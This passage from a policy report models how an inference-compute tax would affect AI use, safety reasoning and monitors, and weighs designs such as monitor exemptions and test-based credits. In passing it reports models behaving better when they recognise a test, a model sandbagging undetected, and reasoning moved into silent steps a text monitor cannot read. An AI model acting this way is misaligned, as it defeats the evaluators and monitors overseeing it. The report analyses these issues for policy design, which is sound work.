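Safety's share of the gains from reasoning will vary by use. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a tenfold increase in reasoning added about 18 points for resisting planted instructions and nothing for refusing harmful requests. A browsing agent depends mostly on the first skill, while a simple chatbot depends mostly on the second. Testers would need to plot monitorability separately, which they could do by giving a monitor the reasoning from the same runs. Safety's share would also differ between models. According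 to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5's score on a hard coding test rose from roughly 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, while GPT-5.5's stayed near 5% or 6%. If both models' safety scores rose at the same rate, safety would make up a small share of the total gain for Fable 5 and a large share for GPT-5.5.

Testers should plot safety against the number of tokens a model actually used, because Gema and colleagues found that this correlated only modestly with the number they requested. Testers could also follow that study in treating a change of less than 2 points as flat, and a larger change with overlapping confidence intervals as noise. By these criteria, many safety curves would have no measurable slope.

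A harder problem is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If longer reasoning makes a model more likely to notice the test and behave well because of it, the measured safety slope will be too steep. Testers can score the samples that mention a test separately, but this misses samples in which the model notices the test but doesn't write that down.

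Changing the main model's reasoning length does not measure the compute that developers use for separate classifiers and monitors, so that compute has to be added to this estimate. It is easier to count because the provider can meter those models directly.

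## Predicting how developers and users would respond to the tax

Even if a government knows how much reasoning adds to capability and safety, it must also predict how much reasoning a tax would remove. No country has tried such a tax, so there is no data on how people respond. Two simple economic models give rough estimates, one for a user deciding how long to run a finished AI model and one for a developer deciding how much to train a new one. Both assume the log-linear rule and omit some responses that could be larger than the ones they predict.

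### How long a user lets a model run

Suppose a user values each percentage point of success at v dollars. C tokens add b·log₁₀(C) points, where b is the gain from a tenfold budget. A token costs p before tax, and the tax adds a fraction t of that price, all of which the provider passes on. The user chooses C to maximise

v · b · log₁₀(C) − p · (1 + t) · C

It pays to keep buying until the next token is worth exactly what it costs. That token adds b / (2.303 · C) points, so the user stops at

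C = v · b / (2.303 · p · (1 + t))

The chosen C is therefore proportional to 1/(1 + t), and performance falls by b·log₁₀(1 + t).

In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens bring a 30% success rate and b is about 17.9 points. At 85 cents per million tokens, the formula then implies that a user who stops at 50 million values a success at about $547.

| Tax rate | Tokens bought | Cut in tokens | Loss, as a share of what a tenfold budget buys | Success rate |
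|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million | | | 30.0% |
| 2% | 49.0 million | 2.0% | 0.9% | 29.8% |
| 10% | 45.5 million | 9.1% | 4.1% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.0 million | 50% | 30.1% | 24.6% |

Performance falls much less than token use because the last tokens are the least useful. The user spends $42.50 in every row, including tax.

In this model, the percentage by which buyers cut their token use doesn't depend on the value v. A thief who expects to make a fortune buys far more tokens than an office worker, but both cut back by the same proportion. The same holds for reasoning that makes a model safer. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one model got about 18 points better at ignoring planted instructions with each tenfold increase in reasoning, almost exactly the slope in AISI's cyber illustration. If people buy both kinds of reasoning on the same terms, a uniform 10% tax lowers both an attacker's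 success and a browsing agent's resistance to attack by 0.7 points. A 100% tax lowers each by 5.4 points.

Some users would abandon a task rather than buy fewer tokens for it. At the best budget, the tokens cost as much as 0.434 · b percentage points of success are worth, or about 7.8 points here, so a task is worth attempting only if its success rate at that budget is above 7.8%. For someone who would have bought 4 million tokens for a 10.4% chance of success, a 100% tax would cut the best budget to 2 million tokens and the chance to 5%. That is below 7.8%, so they would drop the task.

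Other tasks need a minimum number of tokens. AISI's simulated attack on a company network needs 30 million, so an attacker can't save tax by using slightly fewer. At 85 cents per million, those tokens cost $25.50. A 100% tax would raise that to $51, which won't deter anyone who expects to steal thousands of dollars. Safety reasoning is easier to trim a little at a time. The formula's prediction of equal cuts may therefore make a uniform tax look better than it is, though no data show by how much.

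### How sensitive buyers are to price

The model implies that a buyer's total spending stays the same whatever the price. Economists call this a price elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity bought by about 1%. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives an invented example of a bank with $2 million approved for reviewing contracts. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts on the same budget. With a 10% tax, that budget would cover about 9% fewer contracts than without it.

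Measured elasticities are close to this. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities "just above one". They compared different providers' prices for the same open-weight model, so part of the response came from customers switching to a cheaper provider. Customers couldn't avoid a tax on every provider by switching, so they should respond less to it.

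More recent figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the marketplace's elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. Between early January and mid-November, the average price per token fell by 83% and paid use rose 44-fold. Much of that growth probably came from new customers and better models and would have happened at steady prices, so the high early figure is weak evidence of how buyers would respond to a tax. The data also exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from AI companies.

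With an elasticity of ε, a tax at rate t multiplies token use by (1 + t)^(−ε). The elasticity of 0.5 in this table is an assumption for a market where buyers have no untaxed supplier.

| Elasticity | Cut in tokens at 2% | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 2.3% | 10.8% | 56% |
| 1.6 | 3.1% | 14.1% | 67% |

Companies that use AI heavily monitor what they spend on it. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. The share of use going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), Ramp's economist said that the companies using AI most were slowing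 their spending fastest. Token prices were falling at the time, so these companies were not reacting to higher token prices. But their behaviour suggests that a tax would lead many of them to choose a cheaper model before shortening any task.

Other customers keep using the same model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that users who adopted certain models when those models first solved their problem were unusually loyal.

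About 40% of the people who started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. Once a company has built its systems around one model, a 10% tax is unlikely to make it rebuild them.

### How quickly falling prices cancel the tax

Prices have been falling fast enough to hide a small tax, although the rate depends on the measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year (0.10 log points), or about 52% (0.73 log points) after adjusting for quality. The effective price that businesses on Ramp's platform pay fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, partly because they moved to cheaper models. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year.

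If each trend continued at a steady rate, prices including tax would return to their old level after these intervals:

| Price measure | 2% tax | 10% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model (Zhu) | 10 weeks | 11 months | 7 years |
| Adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 10 days | 7 weeks | 11 months |
| What businesses pay (Ramp) | 7 days | 5 weeks | 8 months |
| Fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | 3 days | 2 weeks | 14 weeks |

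A single price cut can outweigh even a high tax. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). A 100% tax would have raised the new price to only $2.40.

Even after prices have fallen, a 10% tax keeps use about 9% below what it would otherwise have been. Because use is growing, this means it reaches any given level between two weeks and eleven months later than it would have without the tax. Some buyers don't benefit from falling token prices. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

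### How a developer trades inference for training

A developer planning a new model can respond by training it more, so that it needs less inference to do the same work. Let T be training compute, q its price per unit, C the inference compute used on each task and n the number of tasks the model will do over its life. Here p is the price of a unit of inference compute. The developer minimises

q · T + n · p · (1 + t) · C

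while holding capability, b·log₁₀(C) + d·log₁₀(T), at a fixed level. The symbol d is the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute. The cheapest mix multiplies training by (1 + t)^(b/(b+d)) and inference by (1 + t)^(−d/(b+d)).

When the two slopes are equal, the cheapest plan spends the same amount on training and inference. If a 100% tax doubles the price of inference, the cheapest plan is to train 1.41 times as much and use 0.71 times as much inference, which raises spending on each to 1.41 times its previous level. Under Epoch AI's 2023 rule of thumb, d is between b and 2b, so the table shows results for both d = b and d = 2b.

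| Tax on inference | Training compute if d = b | Inference if d = b | Training compute if d = 2b | Inference if d = 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.01 | × 0.99 | × 1.01 | × 0.99 |
| 10% | × 1.05 | × 0.95 | × 1.03 | × 0.94 |
| 100% | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 1.26 | × 0.63 |

This shift makes the weights more dangerous. If d is also 17.9 points, training 1.41 times as much adds about 2.7 points of success at any inference budget. A thief who runs stolen weights on untaxed chips gets all of that gain. An inference tax would then reduce the hazard from using the model but slightly increase the hazard from the weights existing at all. A training tax would have the opposite effect, and taxing both at the same rate would leave the mix of training and inference unchanged.

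The predicted increase in training depends heavily on the assumption that capability is fixed. If the developer can also settle for a weaker model, and each point of capability is still worth the same to it, its best response to an inference tax is to keep training unchanged and cut inference to 1/(1 + t) of its previous level. Under a 100% tax, training could therefore increase by anywhere from zero to 41%. Developers who must match a rival's scores are probably nearer the top of that range. Developers can't retrain a model that is already on sale, so nearly all of the response in the first months would be a change in inference.

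How easily training and inference can replace each other also depends on the task. In a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and a good scoring system can pick the best answer, but this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. On hard tasks, developers may already rely mainly on training and have little inference to replace.

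The unit of the tax also affects model size. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the usual guideline of about 20 training tokens per weight, which ignores the cost of running the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers who expect to sample many answers per question should instead train a smaller model on far more text. A tax per operation preserves the small model's advantage, but a tax per token weakens it, because a small model uses less computation per token but is taxed the same amount.

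### What happens when chips are scarce

Both models assume that buyers can get as much computing power as they are willing to pay for, but in 2026 they often couldn't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of using an AI chip. New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but data centres take more than a month to build, so supply could not adjust as soon as a tax took effect.

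If the number of chips is fixed and all are in use, a tax on every use of them would at first have almost no effect on the amount of computing. Buyers can't pay more in total than before, so the rent chip owners receive falls until all the chips are in use again, and the government's revenue comes from the owners. Risk falls only later, if companies respond to lower rents by building fewer data centres.

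A tax on inference alone would move some chips from inference to training. Suppose the two uses each take half of the chips, and spending on each, including tax, stays constant. Under a 100% tax on inference, training's share of the chips would rise to two thirds, and chip rents would fall by 25%. Under a 10% tax, training's share would rise only to 52%. These figures assume that every chip can do either job and that no chips leave the country.

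In real markets, chips could also move to other companies' systems, such as those that recommend videos and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Default settings and free users

In the user's model, the amount of reasoning falls smoothly as the price rises. In practice, people choose between a few effort settings, and many never change the default. Dubach reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens on a set of benchmarks at maximum effort and about a tenth as many at low effort. In the smooth model, a cut that large would require a 900% tax.

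A small tax can therefore sharply reduce the number of tokens a few users buy. Suppose low effort costs $1 and maximum effort costs $10, and a user thinks the better answer is worth an extra $9.50. Without a tax, maximum effort costs $9 more, so the user chooses it. With a 10% tax, it costs $9.90 more, so the user switches to low effort and buys 90% fewer tokens. A user who thinks the better answer is worth an extra $20 would not switch until the tax passed 122%.

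Users who choose for themselves make these switches at different rates, which average out, but a developer that changes the default switches everyone at once. Employers can do the same, and Ramp's economist told Roytburg that companies were already setting defaults that steer staff away from frontier models.

Free users are the most likely to lose reasoning, because the developer can't pass the tax on to them. Suppose a free chatbot answers 100 million questions a day with 2,000 reasoning tokens each. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax is $36.5 million a year, and cutting the default to 200 tokens saves almost $33 million. A tax on sales alone wouldn't create this incentive, since free answers have no sale price. Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee are in a similar position, because they see no charge for longer reasoning and the developer decides how much they get.

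Switching reasoning off does more harm than trimming it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, long reasoning roughly doubled one model's resistance to planted instructions. A company that turned off a browsing agent's reasoning to save tax could lose most of that protection, whereas the smooth model predicts a loss of less than one point at a 10% tax rate.

### Larger models and unreadable reasoning

A fixed charge per token also raises the price of weak, cheap models proportionally more than that of capable, expensive ones. AISI's costs imply that Opus tokens were about 71 times as expensive as DeepSeek V4-Pro's. Adding 50 cents per million tokens to both would leave Opus only 2.6 times as expensive, so some users would move to the more capable model and use fewer tokens. A percentage tax would leave the ratio at 71. Dubach cites a survey in which open-weight models handled 19% of companies' tokens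 but received 4% of their spending, so the choice between the two taxes would affect a good deal of business use.

If a larger model reasons more briefly, overseers have less text to check. Monitoring becomes harder still if developers move reasoning out of text altogether. A model can pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words, and a monitor that reads only text would miss those steps. Suppose a developer replaces 9,000 of a model's 10,000 reasoning tokens with silent steps that take the same computation. A per-token charge on that reasoning would fall by 90%.

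A tax on visible text could encourage developers to replace written reasoning with silent steps. There is no evidence yet of a developer doing this to save tax, and the change would need new training methods, so a tax of a few per cent is unlikely to be the deciding reason. A tax per operation would not reward the change, because silent steps need arithmetic too. Nor would a tax set as a percentage of the sale price, provided the developer charged the same for the answer.

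### Who decides on safety reasoning

The formula for the user's choice includes only what reasoning is worth to the buyer. An agent's owner has a reason to pay for thinking that helps it resist planted instructions, because this protects the owner's private data. But when a monitor stops an agent from attacking somebody else's network, most of the benefit goes to outsiders. If outsiders gain as much as the buyer, the buyer will purchase only half the amount of reasoning that would be best for everyone. A 10% tax lowers this to about 45% of the best amount.

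Developers pay for most monitors and classifiers themselves, and might cut these first. Customers seldom notice a missing monitor, and a monitor uses chips that could be earning money. Margins are also under pressure, as Phillips describes, because token prices have fallen while chip rents have risen. But a developer might instead cut its safeguards last, since a serious accident could lead to lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation. Cutting the cheapest safeguards, such as Anthropic's latest classifiers, would also save little.

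A hypothetical agent service shows how a tax could affect a developer's decision to keep a monitor. Each run sells for $1.20, with computing costs of $1.00 for the agent and 15 cents for the monitor, leaving a profit of 5 cents. A 10% tax on computing adds 11.5 cents and turns the profit into a loss of 6.5 cents. The developer could then make a profit of 10 cents by either dropping the monitor or keeping it and raising the price by 16.5 cents.

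Yet the developer could already have saved 15 cents per run by dropping the monitor before the tax, and the tax adds only 1.5 cents to that saving. Such a small change would matter only if whatever kept the monitor in place, whether law, reputation or the developer's own caution, was weak. The tax is more likely to threaten monitoring at a developer with thin profits and customers who will leave if it raises its prices, because that developer has to cut something. OpenAI kept monitoring all of Astra's external tool use in a year when chip prices rose by about 30%, which suggests that a large developer can absorb a bigger cost increase than a 10% tax. Smaller companies that run open-weight models publish much less about their monitoring, and they may have less to lose by giving it up.

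## Designing the tax so that it does not penalise safety reasoning

A flat tax on inference applies the same rate to a monitor as to the agent it watches. Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades, because factories also use some of their inputs to clean up their pollution.

### Taxing the fuel that runs the scrubber

A scrubber uses energy to remove pollutants from a power station's exhaust. Suppose a station burns 100 tonnes of coal a day at $50 a tonne. Each tonne releases one unit of sulphur dioxide, which does $20 of harm to the neighbours. A scrubber would remove 90% of the gas but would need another 5 tonnes of coal a day. The table shows what the station would pay each day for coal and tax, ignoring the price of the scrubber itself.

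| Policy | Without scrubber | With scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $5,000 | $5,250 |
| $20 per tonne of coal | $7,000 | $7,350 |
| $20 per tonne, with the scrubber's coal exempt | $7,000 | $7,250 |
| $20 per unit of gas released | $7,000 | $5,460 |
| $20 per tonne, with a refund of $20 per unit captured | $7,000 | $5,460 |

The coal tax raises the cost of running the scrubber from $250 to $350 a day, although the scrubber prevents $1,790 of harm. Exempting the scrubber's coal removes that penalty, but the station's owner still has no reason to install a scrubber. Taxing the gas or paying for each unit captured would provide one.

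*A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) explains that a tax on pollution rewards every way of reducing it, including cleaner fuel and scrubbers, while a tax on the industry's output rewards only lower output. The paper estimates that, with no other taxes in place, an output tax brings less than half the benefit of an emissions tax. Fullerton and Wolverton show that when nobody can measure the pollution, a government can get the same result with a two-part instrument that combines a tax on a purchased good with a subsidy for a clean activity. For example, a buyer pays a deposit on every bottle and gets it back by returning the empty one.

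A refund for safety requires measurement, just as the refund in the last row of the table depends on the amount of gas captured. This complicates pairing such a refund with a tax on inference, which seems the natural substitute for taxing catastrophic risk from AI, since nobody can meter that risk. *Green Taxes and Administrative Costs* (Smulders and Vollebergh, 2001) adds the government's own costs to the comparison. A new tax or subsidy is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed the fixed cost of setting it up, which is higher when there are many taxpayers or the base is hard to measure. Anthropic's latest classifiers use so little compute that exempting them may not justify the paperwork. Under a 10% tax on inference, exempting a monitor that costs a fifth as much as its agent would save 2% of the agent's running cost.

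Smulders and Vollebergh also note that the two-part solution works imperfectly when there is more than one pollutant. AI can cause many kinds of harm. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to stop an agent from attacking a network, so a single refund per safety token would pay too much for one safeguard and too little for another.

### When the best uniform rate is zero or negative

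If the government can't separate safety reasoning from other inference, it has to tax both at the same rate. Diamond's formula for that rate weights the harm from each use by how much buyers cut back on that use in response to the tax. The formula also works for protective uses if their harm is counted as a negative number.

Suppose that a tax of $1 per million tokens would lead attackers to give up 2 million tokens a month, offices 14 million, and operators of monitors and other safety reasoning 4 million. Each million tokens does $10 of harm in an attack and none in an office. Each million tokens of safety reasoning prevents s dollars of harm to outsiders. The best uniform tax per million tokens is

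t* = (10 × 2 + 0 × 14 − s × 4) / (2 + 14 + 4) = 1 − s/5

| Harm prevented per million safety tokens (s) | Best uniform tax per million tokens |
|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 |
| $2 | $0.60 |
| $5 | zero |
| $8 | −$0.60 |

The rate in the last row is negative, so the government would have to pay 60 cents for every million tokens anyone used, including attackers. No government should do that, which suggests that a single rate for all inference is the wrong policy.

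If attackers respond little to price, safety reasoning needs to prevent much less harm to bring the rate to zero. If they cut their use by only half a million tokens, preventing $1.25 of harm per million tokens would be enough.

Ordinary work may also benefit outsiders. Albrecht argues that the right tax on compute could be negative, because companies learn from one another's training and because a general-purpose technology leads to inventions its makers can't charge for. If each million office tokens were worth $1 to outsiders, every rate in the table would fall by another 70 cents. But Albrecht doubts that anyone knows enough to set the right subsidy, and he is generally sceptical of arguments from external effects. The same doubt applies to the $10 of harm from attacks.

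In this example, if s is $5, the best uniform tax is zero, but exempting safety tokens and taxing the rest at $1.25 per million would make society $12.50 a month better off. Adding a subsidy of $5 per million safety tokens would bring another $50 a month, but it would also make cheating more attractive. An operator who passed off a million ordinary tokens as safety tokens would gain $6.25 with the subsidy, compared with $1.25 under the exemption alone.

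### The objection that an input tax wastes output

Some economists object to taxing compute at all. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under standard assumptions, a government should not tax the goods that firms use in production. Suppose a firm can do a job with $100 of compute or with $110 of other inputs. A 20% tax raises the cost of the compute to $120, so the firm switches. It now uses $10 more in resources to do the same job, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would raise money without changing how the firm makes it.

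In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood apply this result to AI. They would tax tokens only in final consumption, through existing sales or value-added taxes, and exempt businesses. They see compute taxes mainly as a tool for a distant economy in which AI systems absorb much of their own output. According to the editor's note in *Future tax policy*, Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Albrecht takes the same view of production taxes and stresses that the cost of a compute tax would spread through every product that depends on AI, from drug discovery to weather forecasts.

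The theorem does not rule out a tax on harm, because it assumes that buyers of compute already pay for any harm they cause. Korinek and Lockwood say they study taxes that raise revenue and leave out taxes that correct external harms, such as existential risk. They also list taxing such harms among the standard lessons of public finance. If the compute in the example did $15 of expected harm to outsiders, its full cost would be $115. A $15 tax would then lead the firm to choose the $110 alternative, and society would save $5.

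This reply justifies a tax only on compute that does harm, up to the amount of that harm. If the firm's compute were harmless, as most inference is, the tax would still waste $10. A tax would also charge developers twice for any harm the courts already made them pay for, although a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. Production efficiency is therefore a good reason to aim a risk tax narrowly, but a poor reason to exempt businesses, since they probably run most of the long agent tasks.

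### Exempting separate safeguard models

A narrower tax would have to separate safety reasoning from all other reasoning, which cannot be done within a single answer. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to find outdated software on a company's network. While reasoning, the agent notices that one address on its list belongs to another company and removes it. That step keeps the agent from probing the other company's computer, and it also makes the report correct. If the step took 200 tokens, no accounting rule could determine how many of them were for safety.

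Labelling passages about safety policy as tax-free would not solve the problem, because developers could train their models to mention policy at every step. The extra text would reduce their tax without making anyone safer, and monitors would have to read through it. Ri and colleagues found that most apparent changes of mind in a model's reasoning about harmful requests don't affect its answer, so an auditor couldn't judge the value of such passages by reading them.

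A separate monitor is much easier to exempt. It receives its own requests, so the provider can count its tokens as it would for any other model. A government could exempt those tokens and still tax the main model's reasoning in full.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a test for such exemptions in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They wrote it for laws that count the compute used in development. These laws raise the same problem, because developers have a reason to do less safety work if it counts towards a legal threshold. The test lets developers exclude from the count work they do only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks.

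Casper and colleagues acknowledge that safety and capability work cannot be cleanly separated, and that developers can present one as the other, a practice known as safetywashing. They would therefore require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

If monitors were exempt from the tax, the most likely way to cheat would be to call a useful assistant a monitor. A second model that reads an agent's code and reports mistakes may catch sabotage, but it also helps the agent write better code. An auditor could run the agent on ordinary tasks with and without the second model, and deny the exemption if the agent scored lower without it. A simpler rule would exempt only models that can only give a score, raise an alarm or block an action. This would cover Anthropic's classifiers but not a model that picks the best of a hundred answers. The rule would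 also have to withdraw the exemption if the developer later trained on the monitor's output.

A cap would limit what an operator could gain by mislabelling tokens. Suppose exempt monitor tokens can't exceed a quarter of the agent's tokens. An honest operator with 80 million agent tokens and 20 million monitor tokens gets the full exemption. If the operator relabels half of the agent tokens as monitor tokens, leaving 40 million agent tokens and 60 million monitor tokens, only 10 million are exempt. A sudden rise in monitoring just after the tax began, with no rise in alarms or blocked actions, would also be a warning sign of mislabelling.

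Albrecht warns that every exemption becomes a target for lobbying. That is a reason to start with one narrow exemption and refuse requests to extend it to medical AI, climate modelling or national security, which are useful but don't make the models safer.

### Paying for measured safety

Exempting monitors from the tax removes the penalty on them but gives developers no reason to run better ones. A tax credit based on test results would give them a reason. Testers would attack the complete system, including its monitors, and the developer would receive a larger credit if fewer attacks succeeded. If the benchmark was 40 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, a developer whose system allowed 10 would receive three quarters of the maximum credit.

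This approach avoids classifying tokens. A developer would earn the same credit whether it stopped attacks with longer reasoning, a separate classifier or better training, so it could choose the cheapest method. OpenAI got most prompt injections under control by training its model against an automated attacker. A credit would reward that work, but an exemption for monitors would not.

The benchmark has to be the same for everyone. Suppose the power station switches to coal with twice as much sulphur, while the tax stays at $20 per tonne and the refund at $20 per unit captured. With its scrubber running, the station pays $2,100 in tax and collects $3,780 in refunds, although it now releases twice as much gas. A developer paid for each attack its monitor caught could likewise profit from a badly behaved model. Measuring the attacks that still succeed instead removes that incentive.

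Developers could also train on the test questions, which would show up as a large gap between results on published and secret questions. They could build models that refuse nearly everything during a test, which a count of needless refusals would reveal. Models that recognise a test and behave better because of it are harder to deal with. It would be suspicious if a system did very well in tests but had a normal rate of real incidents. For catastrophic harms, however, there are too few incidents to make this comparison.

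Rare failures are also expensive to measure because they require so many tests. If a system withstands all n attacks in a test, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attacks, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Tests for a tax credit could distinguish bad systems from good ones fairly cheaply, but distinguishing good systems from excellent ones would cost much more.

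Refunds can also lead firms to put too much effort into abatement technology and too little into reducing output. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner found this in schemes that return emission payments to the firms that made them. An AI company with a generous credit might likewise add monitors to a thousand risky agents when it would be cheaper to run fewer of them. Hagem and colleagues note that governments may accept this distortion because an ordinary tax is politically impossible, or because they want to protect output.

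### Charging only for long tasks

A government could instead leave short tasks untaxed. Suppose each task has an allowance of 10 million tokens and the tax is $5 per million above it. A developer owes nothing when its chatbot reasons for 2,000 tokens, so it has no reason to cut the reasoning that free users get. Someone who runs a 50-million-token attack owes $200. The allowance would not help a browsing agent on a long task. The agent's reasoning protects it from planted instructions for as long as it runs, so its monitor would still need an exemption.

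Faivre and Cen warn that thresholds encourage taxpayers to restructure their activity or stay just below the cutoff. The charge should therefore apply only to tokens above the allowance. If it applied to the whole task, going one token over the allowance would cost $50, and an operator might stop an agent before its last safety check.

The main weakness of a per-task allowance is that users can split tasks. An attacker could stop at 10 million tokens, have the model write a summary, and paste it into a new task. The attacker would owe nothing on five tasks of 10 million tokens each. Agents already replace old text with summaries to save space, so this would take little extra work. Providers might notice many tasks that end just below the allowance, or new tasks that begin with text from old ones. They could add up a customer's tokens over a month, but a firm with thousands of office workers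 would then exceed any limit low enough to catch an attacker.

Splitting a task across several accounts would be harder to detect. Ansari lists spreading queries over many fake identities as a threat to any regulation of inference. Governments could require providers to verify their customers' identities, but most proposals for such checks concern training, which involves a few large, identifiable buyers. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs. Linking those requests would also require recording what each customer does, and Ansari notes that this intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does.

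### Taxing training and inference together

An allowance and an exemption for monitors would both leave developers with a reason to do more training and less inference. A government can remove that reason by taxing training and inference at the same rate. Suppose a developer spends equal amounts on training and inference, and each contributes equally to capability. A 10% tax on both would raise about as much as a 20% tax on inference alone. Under the simple model of a developer's choices, the inference tax would lead the developer to do about 10% more training to reach the same capability, while the tax on both would not change the amount of training.

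A single rate also makes it pointless to disguise one kind of compute as the other. The tax office would no longer have to find out whether a developer later trained on the answers it had sold to customers. Cheating would mean moving work abroad or hiding chips, and it would show up as electricity use or chip purchases too large for the compute declared. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax covering a company's use of its own data centres has to be a fixed charge per unit, because there is no purchase to take a percentage of. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax but would welcome a combination of token and FLOP taxes.

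Gordon and Patel object that a tax on training compute discourages the training that makes models better. For a government worried about dangerous capabilities, discouraging that training is partly the purpose of the tax. But training also makes models safer. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on every kind of training could lead companies to use a model as it is rather than train it further to suit their needs. A combined tax therefore needs exemptions for safety training and testing as well as for monitors, and the test that Casper and colleagues propose would apply to this work almost unchanged.

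### Grading the rate by what a model can do

The four designs so far would tax a weak model's tokens as much as a strong one's. A graded tax would set each model's rate by testing it for dangerous abilities. It might charge nothing for a model that never completes a simulated network attack and 50 cents per million tokens for one that does. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheap and relatively weak model that a flat charge hits hardest, would probably be untaxed.

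The tests would have to use large token budgets. With a cap of 10 million tokens, AISI's simulated attack on a company network would have put even Claude Mythos Preview in the untaxed group. With only ten runs, luck could decide whether a model passed a 30% cutoff, which would cause disputes. A hundred runs would narrow the range of plausible success rates to about 20 percentage points and, at AISI's estimated price for Claude Opus, cost $8,500, which is trivial for a leading developer.

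Developers would want a low grade. They could submit a weakened version for testing or train a model to do badly on purpose. OpenAI has found that Astra can underperform without detection when told to. A provider could also sell a highly graded model under the name of a lower one. Irwin and colleagues discuss the opposite fraud, in which a provider secretly replaces an expensive model with a cheap one. Testers could guard against cheating on the tests and mislabelling by buying access as ordinary customers and repeating the tests. A low-graded model would be worth re-examining if it sold for a high price or solved problems that others in its grade couldn't. Models would also need new tests after significant further training.

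A graded tax would apply the highest rate to the most capable models, whose reasoning and monitoring matter most. It would therefore need an exemption for separate monitors even more than a flat tax would.

Once a government has tested a model well enough to grade it, the government may not need the tax to deal with the danger. Ten runs of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus cost about $850 and can show whether a model is able to complete the attack. A regulator could then require the developer to monitor every agent that uses the model, or limit who has access, whereas the graded tax would add only $15 to the cost of a successful attack that took 30 million tokens. A legal duty to monitor would also protect safety spending more reliably than a tax exemption, because the developer couldn't drop the monitor to save money. But the duty would be the same for a company with 100 agents as for one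 with 100,000, and a tax would still give the larger company a reason to consider whether it needed them all.
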